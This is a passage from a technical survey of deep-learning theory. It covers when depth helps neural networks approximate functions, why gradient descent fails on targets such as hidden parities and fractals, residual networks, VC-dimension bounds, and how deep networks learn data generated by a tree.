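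The tree theorem gives a convincing guarantee for deep networks, but showing that shallow networks fail on a compositional target requires separate lower bounds, like those for the sawtooth. Many functions are not compositional, and for these *Learning Functions* (2016), an early paper on these trees, predicts no advantage from deep convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the input.

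### Slowly varying targets

The known separations between one and two hidden layers use targets or distributions that change with the number of inputs, d. The targets might therefore be hard to approximate because they are steep or require high accuracy, rather than because they have many inputs. In 2019 Safran and colleagues asked whether an exponential gap is still possible when the Lipschitz constant, the error and the radius of the region all stay fixed as d grows. They proved that it is not possible for radial targets, which one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate under these conditions.

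The question was open because the older results cover only very small errors. When they are rescaled so that the function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the inputs lie mostly in a ball of radius 1, Eldan and Shamir's separation applies to errors of order d⁻⁵ and Daniely's to errors of order d⁻³. For d = 100, these are 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶, ignoring constant factors.

#### Inputs spread evenly over a cube

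*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) proves the polynomial upper bound for inputs drawn uniformly from the cube where each coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The bound holds for every Lipschitz target, radial or not, and ε is the root-mean-square error.

Their proof breaks the target into waves, and a list K of d whole numbers sets each wave's direction and frequency. A fast wave with a large amplitude would be steep, so a target with Lipschitz constant L can contain only weak waves at high frequencies. Dropping every wave whose K has Euclidean length above roughly L/ε adds an acceptable error. Each nonzero entry adds at least 1 to the squared length of K, so each remaining list has at most about L²/ε² nonzero entries. For a fixed error, the number of such lists grows only polynomially with d. One hidden layer can approximate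 each wave, as in Barron's proof.

The resulting width is the smaller of

(dε²/L² + 2)^(cL²/ε²) and (L²/(dε²) + 2)^(cd),

where c is a constant. If ε stays fixed while d grows, the first expression is smaller and is a polynomial in d. If d stays fixed while ε shrinks, the second is smaller, and the power of 1/ε is proportional to d. An exponential lower bound for errors that shrink with d is therefore compatible with a polynomial upper bound for a fixed error.

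Such a polynomial can still be enormous. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 100, both expressions equal 3^(100c), or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ if c = 1. Hsu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound only for hidden neurons drawn at random without regard to the target, so networks with well-chosen neurons may be much smaller.

Uniform inputs also make Lipschitz functions unusually easy to approximate. By Poincaré's inequality, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a standard deviation of at most 2/π, or about 0.64, on this cube, whatever the number of inputs. The best constant approximation therefore has an error of at most 0.64, even though the function's values can differ by as much as 2√d between opposite corners.

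#### Inputs gathered in clusters

In the separation that Safran and colleagues presented in 2025, on a ball of radius 1, the error and the Lipschitz constant both stay fixed as d grows. Their target function takes two strings of d bits, x and y, counts the positions where both have a 1, and returns 0 if the count is even and 1 if odd. For x = 110 and y = 101, both have a 1 only in the first position, so the count is 1 and the function returns 1.

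The bits must be scaled down by a factor of 4√d to fit in the ball. Strings with different answers can then be very close together, which would make the target steep. Safran and colleagues therefore attach a label to each of the 2^(2d) pairs of strings. The labels are points in a ball of radius 0.8 in 2d further dimensions, all at least 0.4 apart. This ball has room for 2^(2d) such points because its radius is twice their minimum spacing. The inputs fill a tiny cube around each labelled pair. Any two cubes are at least a fixed distance apart, so the Lipschitz constant stays below 4 for every d.

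Two hidden layers of width 2d compute the target exactly. After scaling the bits back up, the first layer detects each shared 1 with

ReLU(4xᵢ + 4yᵢ − 5) − ReLU(4xᵢ + 4yᵢ − 6),

which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The second layer applies a zigzag function to the total, so that even counts give 0 and odd counts give 1.

A network with one hidden layer and weights of magnitude at most C needs a width of at least exp(c′d) divided by a polynomial in C, for some constant c′ > 0, to reach an average squared error of 1/400. Outputting 1/2 on every input gives an error of 1/4. The proof turns a network that is right on most pairs of strings into one that is right on all of them. It maps each pair to many longer, nearly random pairs with the same answer and averages the network's outputs over them. These mappings flip and reorder bits, which are affine operations, so they need no extra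 layer. The resulting network could be converted into a two-layer threshold circuit with bounded weights, and such circuits are known to need exponential size for this task.

The two theorems are compatible because they weight errors differently. For d = 10, which gives 40 input dimensions, the clusters occupy less than one part in 10⁴⁸ of the ball. If inputs were drawn uniformly from the ball, a network could be wrong on every cluster with almost no effect on its average error, but in the clustered distribution every input lies in a cluster.

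Neither distribution is a good model of real data. Photographs do not resemble uniform noise, and there is no reason to expect real data to form 2^(2d) evenly separated clusters with parity labels. A claim about "slowly varying functions" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and whether the error is allowed to shrink as d grows.

#### Familiar functions

For two familiar functions, the maximum and the median, the known savings from depth at small errors are only polynomial. Dutta and colleagues remark that authors often design the target functions in separation results to make the analysis easier. They approximate the median of d numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 using networks whose width is of order d² with two hidden layers, slightly more than d^(5/3) with four, and d with 45. For 1,000 numbers, ignoring constant factors, those widths are about a million, 100,000 and 1,000.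 They did not try to minimise the number of layers.

The lack of exponential examples among ordinary functions is weak evidence that none exist. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the obstacle from threshold circuits applies even when there is no comparison with a deeper network. Just proving that some well-behaved function needs more than polynomial size with three hidden layers would settle an open problem about circuits.

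### Are real tasks compositional?

The tree theorem matters in practice only if real tasks have this structure. Mhaskar and Poggio argue that images do, because nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones and objects consist of parts that are themselves objects at a smaller scale. They add that a method for analysing images should keep the same form when the image gets larger, and that this requirement leads to layers of small, identical blocks.

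Poggio and colleagues also tested the role of locality on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks whose neurons each take input from only a small patch of the image did significantly better than fully connected ones, even when the weights were not shared across patches. This supports the idea that local structure matters for photographs. It does not show that a shallow network would need exponentially many neurons, because the experiment compared trained networks, which may not have had the best possible weights.

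Poggio has since made a much more general argument, with Maia Fraser in 2024 and in later work. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) starts from a program that computes a function to a given precision in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. Each step changes only a few symbols, so we can unroll the run into a circuit of polynomially many gates, each with at most three inputs. Every efficiently computable function is therefore compositional in this sense, and replacing each gate with a few neurons gives a deep network of polynomial size.

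This is a good reason to expect compact deep networks for tasks that people or computers already perform quickly. But the circuit can have polynomially many layers, far more than the three in the eight-input tree, and its gates are abrupt switches instead of smooth functions. The argument also provides no lower bound for shallow networks. Addition is efficiently computable and needs only one hidden layer, so Poggio's claim that depth is a "mathematical necessity" for efficiently representing such functions is too strong. Poggio and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that compositionality in this broad sense does not guarantee good approximation.

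The premise that real tasks are efficiently computable is an empirical claim that the theorems do not prove. By the count of bits above, almost no Boolean functions are efficiently computable. The premise is plausible for recognising an object, which people do in a fraction of a second, but less so for predicting a system that no known program can predict efficiently. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges theorists to study compositional structure, accepts that even where the premise holds, a compact network may exist without any efficient way to learn it from examples.

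## Can training find the compact deep solution?

In all the constructions so far, somebody worked out the weights by hand or with a computer search. Gradient descent has to find good weights from a random start, which can be much harder. Brunck and colleagues prove a theorem about what two hidden layers can represent, and they list the effect of depth on training as a separate question.

### Parity takes few neurons to compute

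The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For n bits, a single hidden layer of n ReLU neurons can compute it, because parity depends only on the sum s = x₁ + … + xₙ:

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2 ReLU(s − n + 1).

This zigzag is 0 at even sums and 1 at odd ones. At s = 3, for example, it equals 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. A deeper network can compute parity with fewer neurons. The sawtooth g₁₀ is 0 at even multiples of 1/1,024 and 1 at odd multiples, so g₁₀(s/1,024) gives the parity of 1,024 bits. It uses 20 neurons in ten hidden layers, while the zigzag uses 1,024 in one.

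Shallow circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to compute parity. The same is often claimed of shallow networks in general, but a shallow ReLU network needs only 30 neurons for 30 bits, because a neuron can add up its inputs. Suppose a circuit takes the OR of several AND gates, each of which checks the values of some of the bits. If an AND gate leaves one bit unchecked, flipping that bit changes the parity but not the gate's output, so the gate must sometimes be wrong. Every gate therefore has to check all n bits, so it outputs 1 for only one list of bits. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ lists with odd parity, so for 30 bits the circuit needs 536,870,912 AND gates.

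### Why gradient descent misses a hidden subset

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, made the task harder by hiding which bits count. They chose a random subset of the d input bits and labelled each input with the parity of that subset. A network can still compute this parity by giving the irrelevant bits a weight of zero. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d neurons, more than enough to compute the parity. As d grew, accuracy after a given number of steps fell, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

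The reason is that the gradient contains almost no information about the subset. Write the labels as h(x) = 1 or −1, and let q(x) be the derivative of the network's output with respect to one of its weights. For half the squared gap, the derivative of the average loss with respect to that weight is

average of N(x)q(x) − average of h(x)q(x).

Only the second term depends on the subset. There are 2ᵈ subsets, and the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A fixed function q therefore cannot correlate strongly with many of them. By Bessel's inequality, the squared second term, summed over all 2ᵈ subsets, is at most the average of q², so its expected value for a random subset is at most that average divided by 2ᵈ.

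The part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically at most about 1/33,000 the size of q for d = 30, and about 10⁻¹⁵ for d = 100. An average over m random examples has a sampling error of roughly 1/√m on the same scale, so measuring this signal takes on the order of 2ᵈ examples, or about a billion for d = 30. The bound applies to every architecture whose derivatives are not enormous, so adding layers doesn't help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a similar bound by Shamir for periodic functions of v·x with an unknown direction v, so the problem is not limited to bits.

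Each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, for the unknown subset, and slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to solve for it by elimination. The examples therefore contain enough information to find the subset, and the failure comes from the training method.

The proof of failure does not cover every form of gradient descent. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the method needs exponentially many steps if each gradient has a tiny but arbitrary error. Ordinary training computes gradients on individual examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 bound does not rule out learning parity this way, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the subset from such gradients. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) had already suggested that a careful choice of starting weights would make random parities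 learnable. Later work proved that training on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. But this requires a network designed for the purpose, so it gives little reason to expect ordinary training to succeed.

Another of the 2017 experiments shows how much training on intermediate results can help. Each example consisted of k small images of a line sloping up or down, and its label was the parity of the k slopes. The architecture matched the structure of the task: one network scored each image, and another combined the scores. When trained only on the final label, it learned more slowly as k grew, until it made no progress. When training also used the slope of each image as a label, 2,500 steps gave better results than 20,000 steps without those labels. A compositional target can therefore be hard to learn, even with a compact network that matches its structure,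 if the training data do not include the intermediate values.

### Details too fine for the gradient

Parity is hard to learn because there are so many possible subsets. A single fixed target can also leave gradient descent without a signal if its details are too fine. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied targets based on fractals such as the Cantor set. To construct that set, we remove the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds, 2ⁿ short intervals remain. The network must output a positive value on these intervals and a negative value on the removed parts. A deep network can fold the intervals onto one another, as it does for the sawtooth, and needs only width 10 and 2n hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the number of neurons must grow exponentially with n.

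Whether training succeeds depends on where the negative examples lie. Suppose they all come from the gaps removed in the last round. In each interval left by the round before, the positive examples lie in the two outer thirds and the negative ones in the middle third, so the two groups have the same average position. These intervals have a total length of only (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹, so a randomly initialised network is unlikely to have a breakpoint in any of them. If it has none, its output and the output's derivatives with respect to the weights are affine on each interval. An affine function has the same average over both groups, so their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly.

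For n = 38, a network with width 10 and 76 hidden layers can classify every example correctly. But by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's theorem, its gradient at the start of training is zero with a probability of at least 99%. The theorem assumes a particular random initialisation and gradients averaged over the whole distribution. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue, but do not prove, that training on random samples is also very likely to fail. The smallest intervals are also only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ long, too short for 64-bit floating-point numbers to resolve near 1.

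Malach and Shalev-Shwartz used much coarser fractals in their experiments. They trained networks on 50,000 examples from a five-level, two-dimensional version of the Cantor set. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, a sufficiently wide network with four hidden layers reached almost zero error. Deeper networks did better than shallower ones and used their weights more efficiently. The best accuracy fell sharply as more of the negative examples came from the finest levels. For another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, this effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

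When the negative examples are spread evenly, a shallow network can already get the largest gaps right. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient-based training of a deep network succeeds only if shallow networks can do noticeably better than guessing on the same target, as they can here. Otherwise, training would fail even if some deep network computes the target exactly.

### Must a shallow network come close first?

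Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved a version of this conjecture. If even extremely wide networks with two hidden layers approximate a target barely better than a network that always outputs 0, then gradient descent on a deep network barely reduces the loss in any polynomial number of steps. At an ordinary initialisation, each derivative of the deep network with respect to a parameter is a moderately steep function of the input, so one of these wide networks can approximate it. If the target has almost no correlation with any of the wide networks, it has almost none with the derivative either, and the gradient is close to zero.

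Telgarsky's sawtooth, which made the strongest expressivity case for depth, is an example. We can turn it into a label that alternates between 1 and −1 on intervals of length 2⁻ⁿ. If q has Lipschitz constant M, it changes by at most M·2⁻ⁿ from one interval to the next while the label changes sign, so the contributions of neighbouring intervals nearly cancel. The average of the label times q is at most M·2⁻ⁿ⁻¹, which for n = 30 is less than M × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Gradient descent therefore cannot learn this target from an ordinary start, even with a network deep enough to compute it.

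The theorem covers only a fixed number of inputs drawn uniformly from a cube, gradients averaged over the whole distribution, and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. Malach and colleagues also note that the targets it rules out are all extremely steep, and that this steepness prevents learning. The theorem does not cover the targets of Eldan and Shamir or of Daniely, since shallow networks seem able to do at least slightly better than a constant on those.

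A good shallow approximation also doesn't guarantee that learning will succeed. A network with one hidden layer can compute any parity exactly, yet gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients cannot find a random one. Malach and colleagues give an exact criterion for "statistical query" algorithms, which receive only approximate averages over the data. Such an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of targets to slightly better than chance if and only if weighted sums of some polynomially long list of fixed functions can approximate every target in the class slightly better than chance. No such list exists for the parities.

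The same criterion rules out some targets that require two hidden layers. One such target depends on the number of positions where two strings of bits both have a 1, as in the clustered example of Safran and colleagues, but counts only positions in an unknown subset. Two hidden layers of polynomial width can compute whether this count is odd. If the subset contains a fixed share of the positions, one hidden layer of polynomial width can do barely better than guessing. Malach and colleagues prove that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn this class of targets, whatever kind of network it outputs.

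The conjecture cannot hold for every starting point, because training that starts at the right weights succeeds trivially. It is well supported for ordinary initialisation and very steep targets, but unproved in general. It also rules out little in practice because, as Malach and Shalev-Shwartz observe, shallow networks often do well on real data and deeper ones improve on them.

### Typical networks have few linear pieces

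Ordinary networks also have far fewer linear pieces than the maximum possible. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick proved that at random initialisation, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, however they are arranged in layers. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons can have up to 65³ = 274,625 pieces along such a line, but typically has on the order of 192.

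The proof relates breakpoints to slopes. A neuron ReLU(z(x) + b) has a breakpoint wherever z crosses the level −b. If b is random with density at most c, the expected number of crossings is at most c times the total distance z moves up and down along the line. In the sawtooth g₁₀, that distance is 1,024 over the unit interval, so one further neuron can add about a thousand breakpoints. At ordinary initialisation the slopes stay moderate from layer to layer, so each neuron adds only a few breakpoints on average.

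With several inputs, the typical number of regions is also independent of depth. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick show that a network with d inputs and m neurons has, on average, at most about (Cm)ᵈ/d! regions, where C is a constant. For two inputs, 80 neurons and C = 1, this is 3,200, close to the maximum of 3,241 for a shallow network of that size. The same 80 neurons arranged in ten hidden layers can produce trillions of regions if the weights are carefully chosen.

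These theorems apply only to random weights, so training could still create more pieces. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, however, the number of pieces stayed far below the maximum during training, even when the networks had to memorise random labels. Exponential numbers of pieces are therefore a poor explanation of why trained deep networks work well. Depth can still help in other ways, because two functions with the same number of pieces can differ greatly in how well they fit a task.

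### When extra layers made training worse

The first widely known difficulty in training deep networks was the vanishing gradient. The derivative of the output with respect to an early weight contains a factor for every later layer. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so in a chain of ten sigmoid neurons with connecting weights of 1, this derivative shrinks to at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about one millionth. Larger weights can instead make it explode. An active ReLU neuron has slope 1, which removes one cause of the shrinkage, and careful initialisation keeps the other factors moderate. This problem differs from the one with parity, where the gradient can be large but barely depends on the target.

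Deep networks can train badly even when their gradients don't vanish. He, Zhang, Ren and Sun showed this with convolutional networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Plain networks had higher training error with 56 layers than with 20 on CIFAR-10, and with 34 layers than with 18 on ImageNet.

Overfitting cannot explain this, because the deeper networks did worse on the examples they were trained on. A lack of expressivity cannot explain it either, because a deeper network can copy the shallower one's layers and use the rest to pass their inputs on unchanged. Its best possible training error is therefore at least as low. Kaiming He and colleagues also considered vanishing gradients unlikely, because their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs of each layer during training, and the gradients did not shrink towards zero. They conjectured that plain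 deep networks converge extremely slowly.

Gradient descent can converge slowly even on very simple problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a single linear layer that must recover the changes of slope in a piecewise-linear curve from its values at n points. Nearly every row of the correct weight matrix has three nonzero entries: 1, −2 and 1. The problem has no misleading local minima, yet gradient descent needs on the order of n^3.5 steps to find these weights, or about ten million for n = 100.

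To solve this, He and colleagues added a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + F(x) instead of F(x), where F usually consists of two layers. If all the weights in F are zero, the block passes x on unchanged. Extra layers therefore start by passing their input on almost unchanged and only have to learn useful corrections, whereas layers in a plain network have to learn to copy their input. When x is a single number, the block's derivative is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 also gives the gradient a direct path back to earlier layers.

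The table gives their error rates on ImageNet validation images, counting only the network's first guess.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Residual connections made almost no difference to the error at 18 layers, but with them the 34-layer network did clearly better than the 18-layer one, instead of slightly worse. The connections added no weights in this comparison. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while the best residual network with 110 layers reached 6.43%. A residual network with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, to a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, higher than that of the 110-layer residual network.

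### Targets that deep networks provably learn

Researchers have proved in a few cases that gradient descent on a deeper network succeeds where a shallow network fails. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, gave what they believe to be the first such proof. Their target function is 1 inside a ball of radius between 1 and 2 around the origin, and 0 outside it. The deeper network has a hidden layer of fixed random neurons, and training adjusts only the output weights. A final step clips the weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1, which acts as a second hidden layer with a single neuron. Clipping makes the task easier because the sum can take any value above 1 inside the ball and any value below 0 outside it.

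Safran and Lee prove that gradient descent reaches any desired average error in polynomial time if the input distribution is the same in every direction and meets some other mild conditions. Without the clip, a network with one hidden layer needs exponential width to bring the average squared error below a constant times d⁻⁴ for some heavy-tailed distributions. They also show that, for a certain bounded distribution, ordinary gradient descent on a shallow network takes about d^(c/√ε) time to reach a small error ε. This time is polynomial in d for any fixed ε and becomes exponential only when ε shrinks as d grows.

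The theorem is far from a practical guarantee because its proof requires a width of at least 12,000⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ neurons, and more training examples than the cube of the width. Safran and Lee did not try to reduce these constants.

*Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) showed how a second hidden layer can learn a useful intermediate quantity. The target functions have the form g(xᵀAx), where A is an unknown matrix, so the output depends only on one quadratic function of the inputs. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. The first hidden layer stays random, the second takes a single large gradient step, and training then fits the output weights on fresh examples.

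The second layer's weights start at zero. After one step, the input to each of its neurons is a multiple of

φ(x′) = average of f(x)K(x, x′) over the training examples x,

where K measures how similar the first layer's outputs are for x and x′. At this stage the network therefore depends on x′ only through the single number φ(x′). When d is large, the part of the target that is quadratic in x is nearly a multiple of xᵀAx. The higher-degree parts contribute much less to φ, so φ is close to a multiple of xᵀAx too. The output layer then only has to learn a function of one variable, which is easy.

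Nichani and colleagues use ReLU(xᵀAx) minus its mean as a target that is hard for shallow networks. Here xᵀAx compares the squared length of one half of x's d coordinates with that of the other half. Their trained network reaches an average squared error of order d^(−1/6) with a number of examples polynomial in d. To reach the same error, a network with one hidden layer needs a width or a largest weight that grows faster than any polynomial in d.

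Both bounds are weak at ordinary sizes. Ignoring constant factors, the error bound d^(−1/6) is 0.46 for d = 100, only about 30% below the 0.67 error of the best constant function on this target. The lower bound for the shallow network has the form exp(C·d^(1/12)·log d), and d^(1/12) is only about 3 for a million inputs. The theorem is more useful for explaining how a hidden layer can find a feature than for estimating how much depth helps.

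Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, also train the first hidden layer. Each input consists of d Gaussian numbers, which the target function reduces in stages. In one example, the target projects the input onto √d unknown directions, applies a cubic polynomial to each projection, adds the results, and applies tanh to a multiple of the sum. For d = 10,000, that reduces 10,000 numbers to 100 and then to one. The researchers prove that, for targets of this type, a network with two hidden layers can recover the directions in its first layer, the sum in its second and the final function in its output weights. For the target described above, this takes roughly d^1.5 training examples.

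The proof trains the layers one at a time on separate examples. It resets the second layer before training it, then gives it a single specially scaled step. It also assumes that the final function has a linear component and the polynomial a quadratic one, so that each stage produces a detectable signal. Targets such as the sign of a product of three hidden quantities fail this condition for much the same reason as parity. The comparison with one hidden layer rests on a heuristic argument and simulations, not a proved lower bound.

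In their simulations, Dandi and colleagues dropped most of these special steps and used standard gradient descent. Training the layers in turn gave a lower error than the lowest they expected from a network with one hidden layer, and training all the layers together appeared to work by the same mechanism. For targets with more stages, they prove only that a single gradient step can recover the next feature if the earlier layers have recovered theirs perfectly.

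## Do fewer neurons mean fewer training examples?

The weights that fit the training examples best can still do badly on new inputs. This seems less likely with a smaller network, because it can compute fewer functions and so has fewer ways to fit the examples by accident. Statistical learning theory makes this intuition precise, but the resulting bounds explain little about the networks people train in practice.

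### The argument from capacity

The VC dimension V of an architecture is the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. With high probability, the error rate on n training examples differs from the error rate on fresh inputs by at most about √(V/n), for all choices of weights at once. The number of examples needed to guarantee a given gap is therefore proportional to V.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proved the upper bound of order W·L·log W used earlier for ReLU networks. It also showed that this bound is nearly tight, because some networks with W weights and biases and L layers, now counting the output layer, have a VC dimension of at least c·W·L·log(W/L) for some positive constant c. If we ignore the logarithm, a deeper network has a smaller upper bound only if it reduces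 W by a larger factor than it increases L. The table compares three fully connected networks with 100 inputs.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Weights and biases | W·L·ln W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of width 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,020,001 | 28 million |
| 10 of width 200 | 2,000 | 382,201 | 54 million |
| 10 of width 50 | 500 | 28,051 | 3.2 million |

The network with 2,000 neurons has a fifth as many neurons as the shallow one, but its bound is almost twice as large. Depth adds capacity because later layers can extract many digits from a single weight, the same method that lets very deep networks store a table in their weights. If the activation is a step function, V is of order W log W regardless of depth.

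When depth saves exponentially many neurons, the extra layers add little to the VC dimension by comparison. A network whose size is polynomial in the number of inputs d also has a polynomial VC dimension, so a learner that could find its best weights would need only polynomially many examples. For a shallow network with exponentially many neurons, the bound is too large to be useful, but that doesn't prove that the network needs exponentially many examples. The bound covers the worst possible data, and a network can do well without that guarantee.

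### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how little these guarantees explain. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with random ones. The table gives results without explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. All four networks fitted the true training labels perfectly.

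| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted about a million random labels from 1,000 categories with 95.20% accuracy.

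A bound on the gap between training and test accuracy is the same for true and random labels if it depends only on the architecture and the number of examples. Inception's gap is 90 percentage points with random labels, so any valid bound of this kind must be at least that large. It therefore cannot explain why the gap is only 14 points with true labels. Regularisation doesn't explain it either, since adding weight decay and random cropping raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

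Memorising labels does not require depth. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n different examples with d inputs each. As with the table of coin tosses, a weighted sum gives each example a different number, and the network needs only one breakpoint per example. For 50,000 images that takes little more than 100,000 parameters, less than a tenth as many as any network in the table has.

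Explanations have since moved from the functions a network can compute to the one that training selects, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. In linear models with more parameters than examples, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Many researchers think that deep networks similarly favor simple or smooth functions. Experiments have also found "double descent", in which test error falls as a model grows, rises until the model is just large enough to fit every example, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Removing neurons from a model larger than that can make its predictions worse.

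Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function with good predictions, and that simplicity depends on how one describes the function. The family sin(αx) has a single parameter α but an infinite VC dimension. Their objection is convincing for simplicity in general, but small weights are a partial exception, because the family of networks whose weights stay below some limit can have a small capacity however many neurons the networks have. Even then, noise limits how small a bound on the gap between training and test error can be. If 10% of labels are unpredictable, a network that fits all its training examples still has an error rate of at least 10% on new ones.

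### Details that the examples miss

A target function can be impossible to recover from a reasonable number of examples even if a very small network approximates it well. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) considered all functions of d inputs that ReLU networks approximate at a given rate α, meaning that for every W, some network with W nonzero weights has a uniform error of at most W^(−α). A learner sees the target's exact value at n points and must reconstruct it everywhere.

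If the networks may have two or more hidden layers, guaranteeing a uniform error of ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) examples, however large α is. With ten inputs (d = 10), α = 1 and ε = 0.01, a network with 100 weights is accurate enough, but finding one can take on the order of 10²⁰ examples. This limit applies to every algorithm that uses only values of the target function, including gradient descent.

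Fewer neurons need not mean fewer training examples, because a small ReLU network can be zero everywhere except on a narrow spike. If the spike lies between the sample points, every example has the value 0, and no method can distinguish the target from the constant 0. Extra layers make this worse because they can produce steeper spikes with few weights. If the number of layers is unlimited, the guaranteed uniform error from n examples does not shrink like any power of 1/n. Low-degree polynomials don't have a comparable problem because they cannot have a narrow spike and be almost zero elsewhere.

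A narrow spike matters much less for the average error. If the allowed number of layers grows no faster than a power of log W, some method reaches a root-mean-square error of roughly n^(−1/(2 + 2/α)), whatever the number of inputs. For α = 1, that is n^(−1/4), so an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. A compact network therefore does reduce the number of examples needed here, though the theorem does not provide an efficient algorithm. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) prove in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* that, with d inputs, the guaranteed error still cannot fall faster than about n^(−1/2 − 1/d). With 100 inputs, reducing it tenfold takes at least about 90 times as many examples, however few weights the target needs.

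The result looks very different for smooth networks of a fixed size. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) considers networks with P parameters, restricted to a bounded set that excludes degenerate cases. For almost any choice of 2P + 1 sample points, the difference between two such networks at those points limits how much they can differ over the whole region. A network with 61 parameters needs 123 points. A spike made of tanh neurons is never exactly zero over a whole region, so it still affects the output away from its peak. That effect can be extremely small, and the constant in the theorem's bound depends on both the points and the allowed parameters. With noisy or rounded data, 123 examples may therefore be far too few.

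### Data generated by a tree

These limits apply when all we know about the target is that a small network can approximate it. Real data may have additional structure that makes learning easier. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies the random hierarchy model, which generates artificial data with a known tree structure.

In the simplest case, each class can be written as any of m pairs of symbols. Each of those symbols can be written as any of m pairs of lower-level symbols, and so on for k levels. The rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and no pair can stand for more than one class or symbol. An input is the string of d = 2ᵏ symbols at the bottom of the tree, and the network has to predict the class at the top.

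With c classes, there are c·m^(d−1) possible inputs. (If the groups contain s symbols instead of two, d = sᵏ and the exponent is (d − 1)/(s − 1).) In the experiments, networks with at least k hidden layers learned the task from about c·mᵏ examples. Networks with one hidden layer needed a roughly constant share of all possible inputs. The table shows both counts for c = m = 8.

| Levels k | Inputs d | Examples for a deep network | All possible inputs |
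|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

For m = 8, the deep network needs c·d³ training examples, which is polynomial in the number of inputs. It counts as having learned the task when its error is below 10% of the error from guessing. The threshold for shallow networks was 70%, which made the comparison lenient towards them. But Cagnetta and colleagues reported the shallow result only for four inputs, so the shallow networks' figures in the last two rows are extrapolations.

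The deep networks needed fewer examples even though all the networks were so wide that extra neurons no longer improved accuracy. Their advantage came from learning which pairs of symbols stand for the same higher-level symbol. Replacing each pair with its higher-level symbol halves the length of the input, and each further layer can repeat the step.

The count c·mᵏ follows from comparing a signal with sampling noise. Pairs with the same meaning occur equally often in each class, while pairs with different meanings usually do not. With v symbols at each level, there are mv meaningful pairs. The random rules make a pair's frequency in a class differ from the average by a relative amount of about √(mv/mᵏ), which is the signal. Among n examples, a given pair appears in a given position and class about n/(cmv) times, so the relative sampling noise is about √(cmv/n). The signal exceeds the noise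 once n is larger than c·mᵏ. Cagnetta and colleagues prove that a simplified network can use this signal in one gradient step, but their evidence for full networks is experimental.

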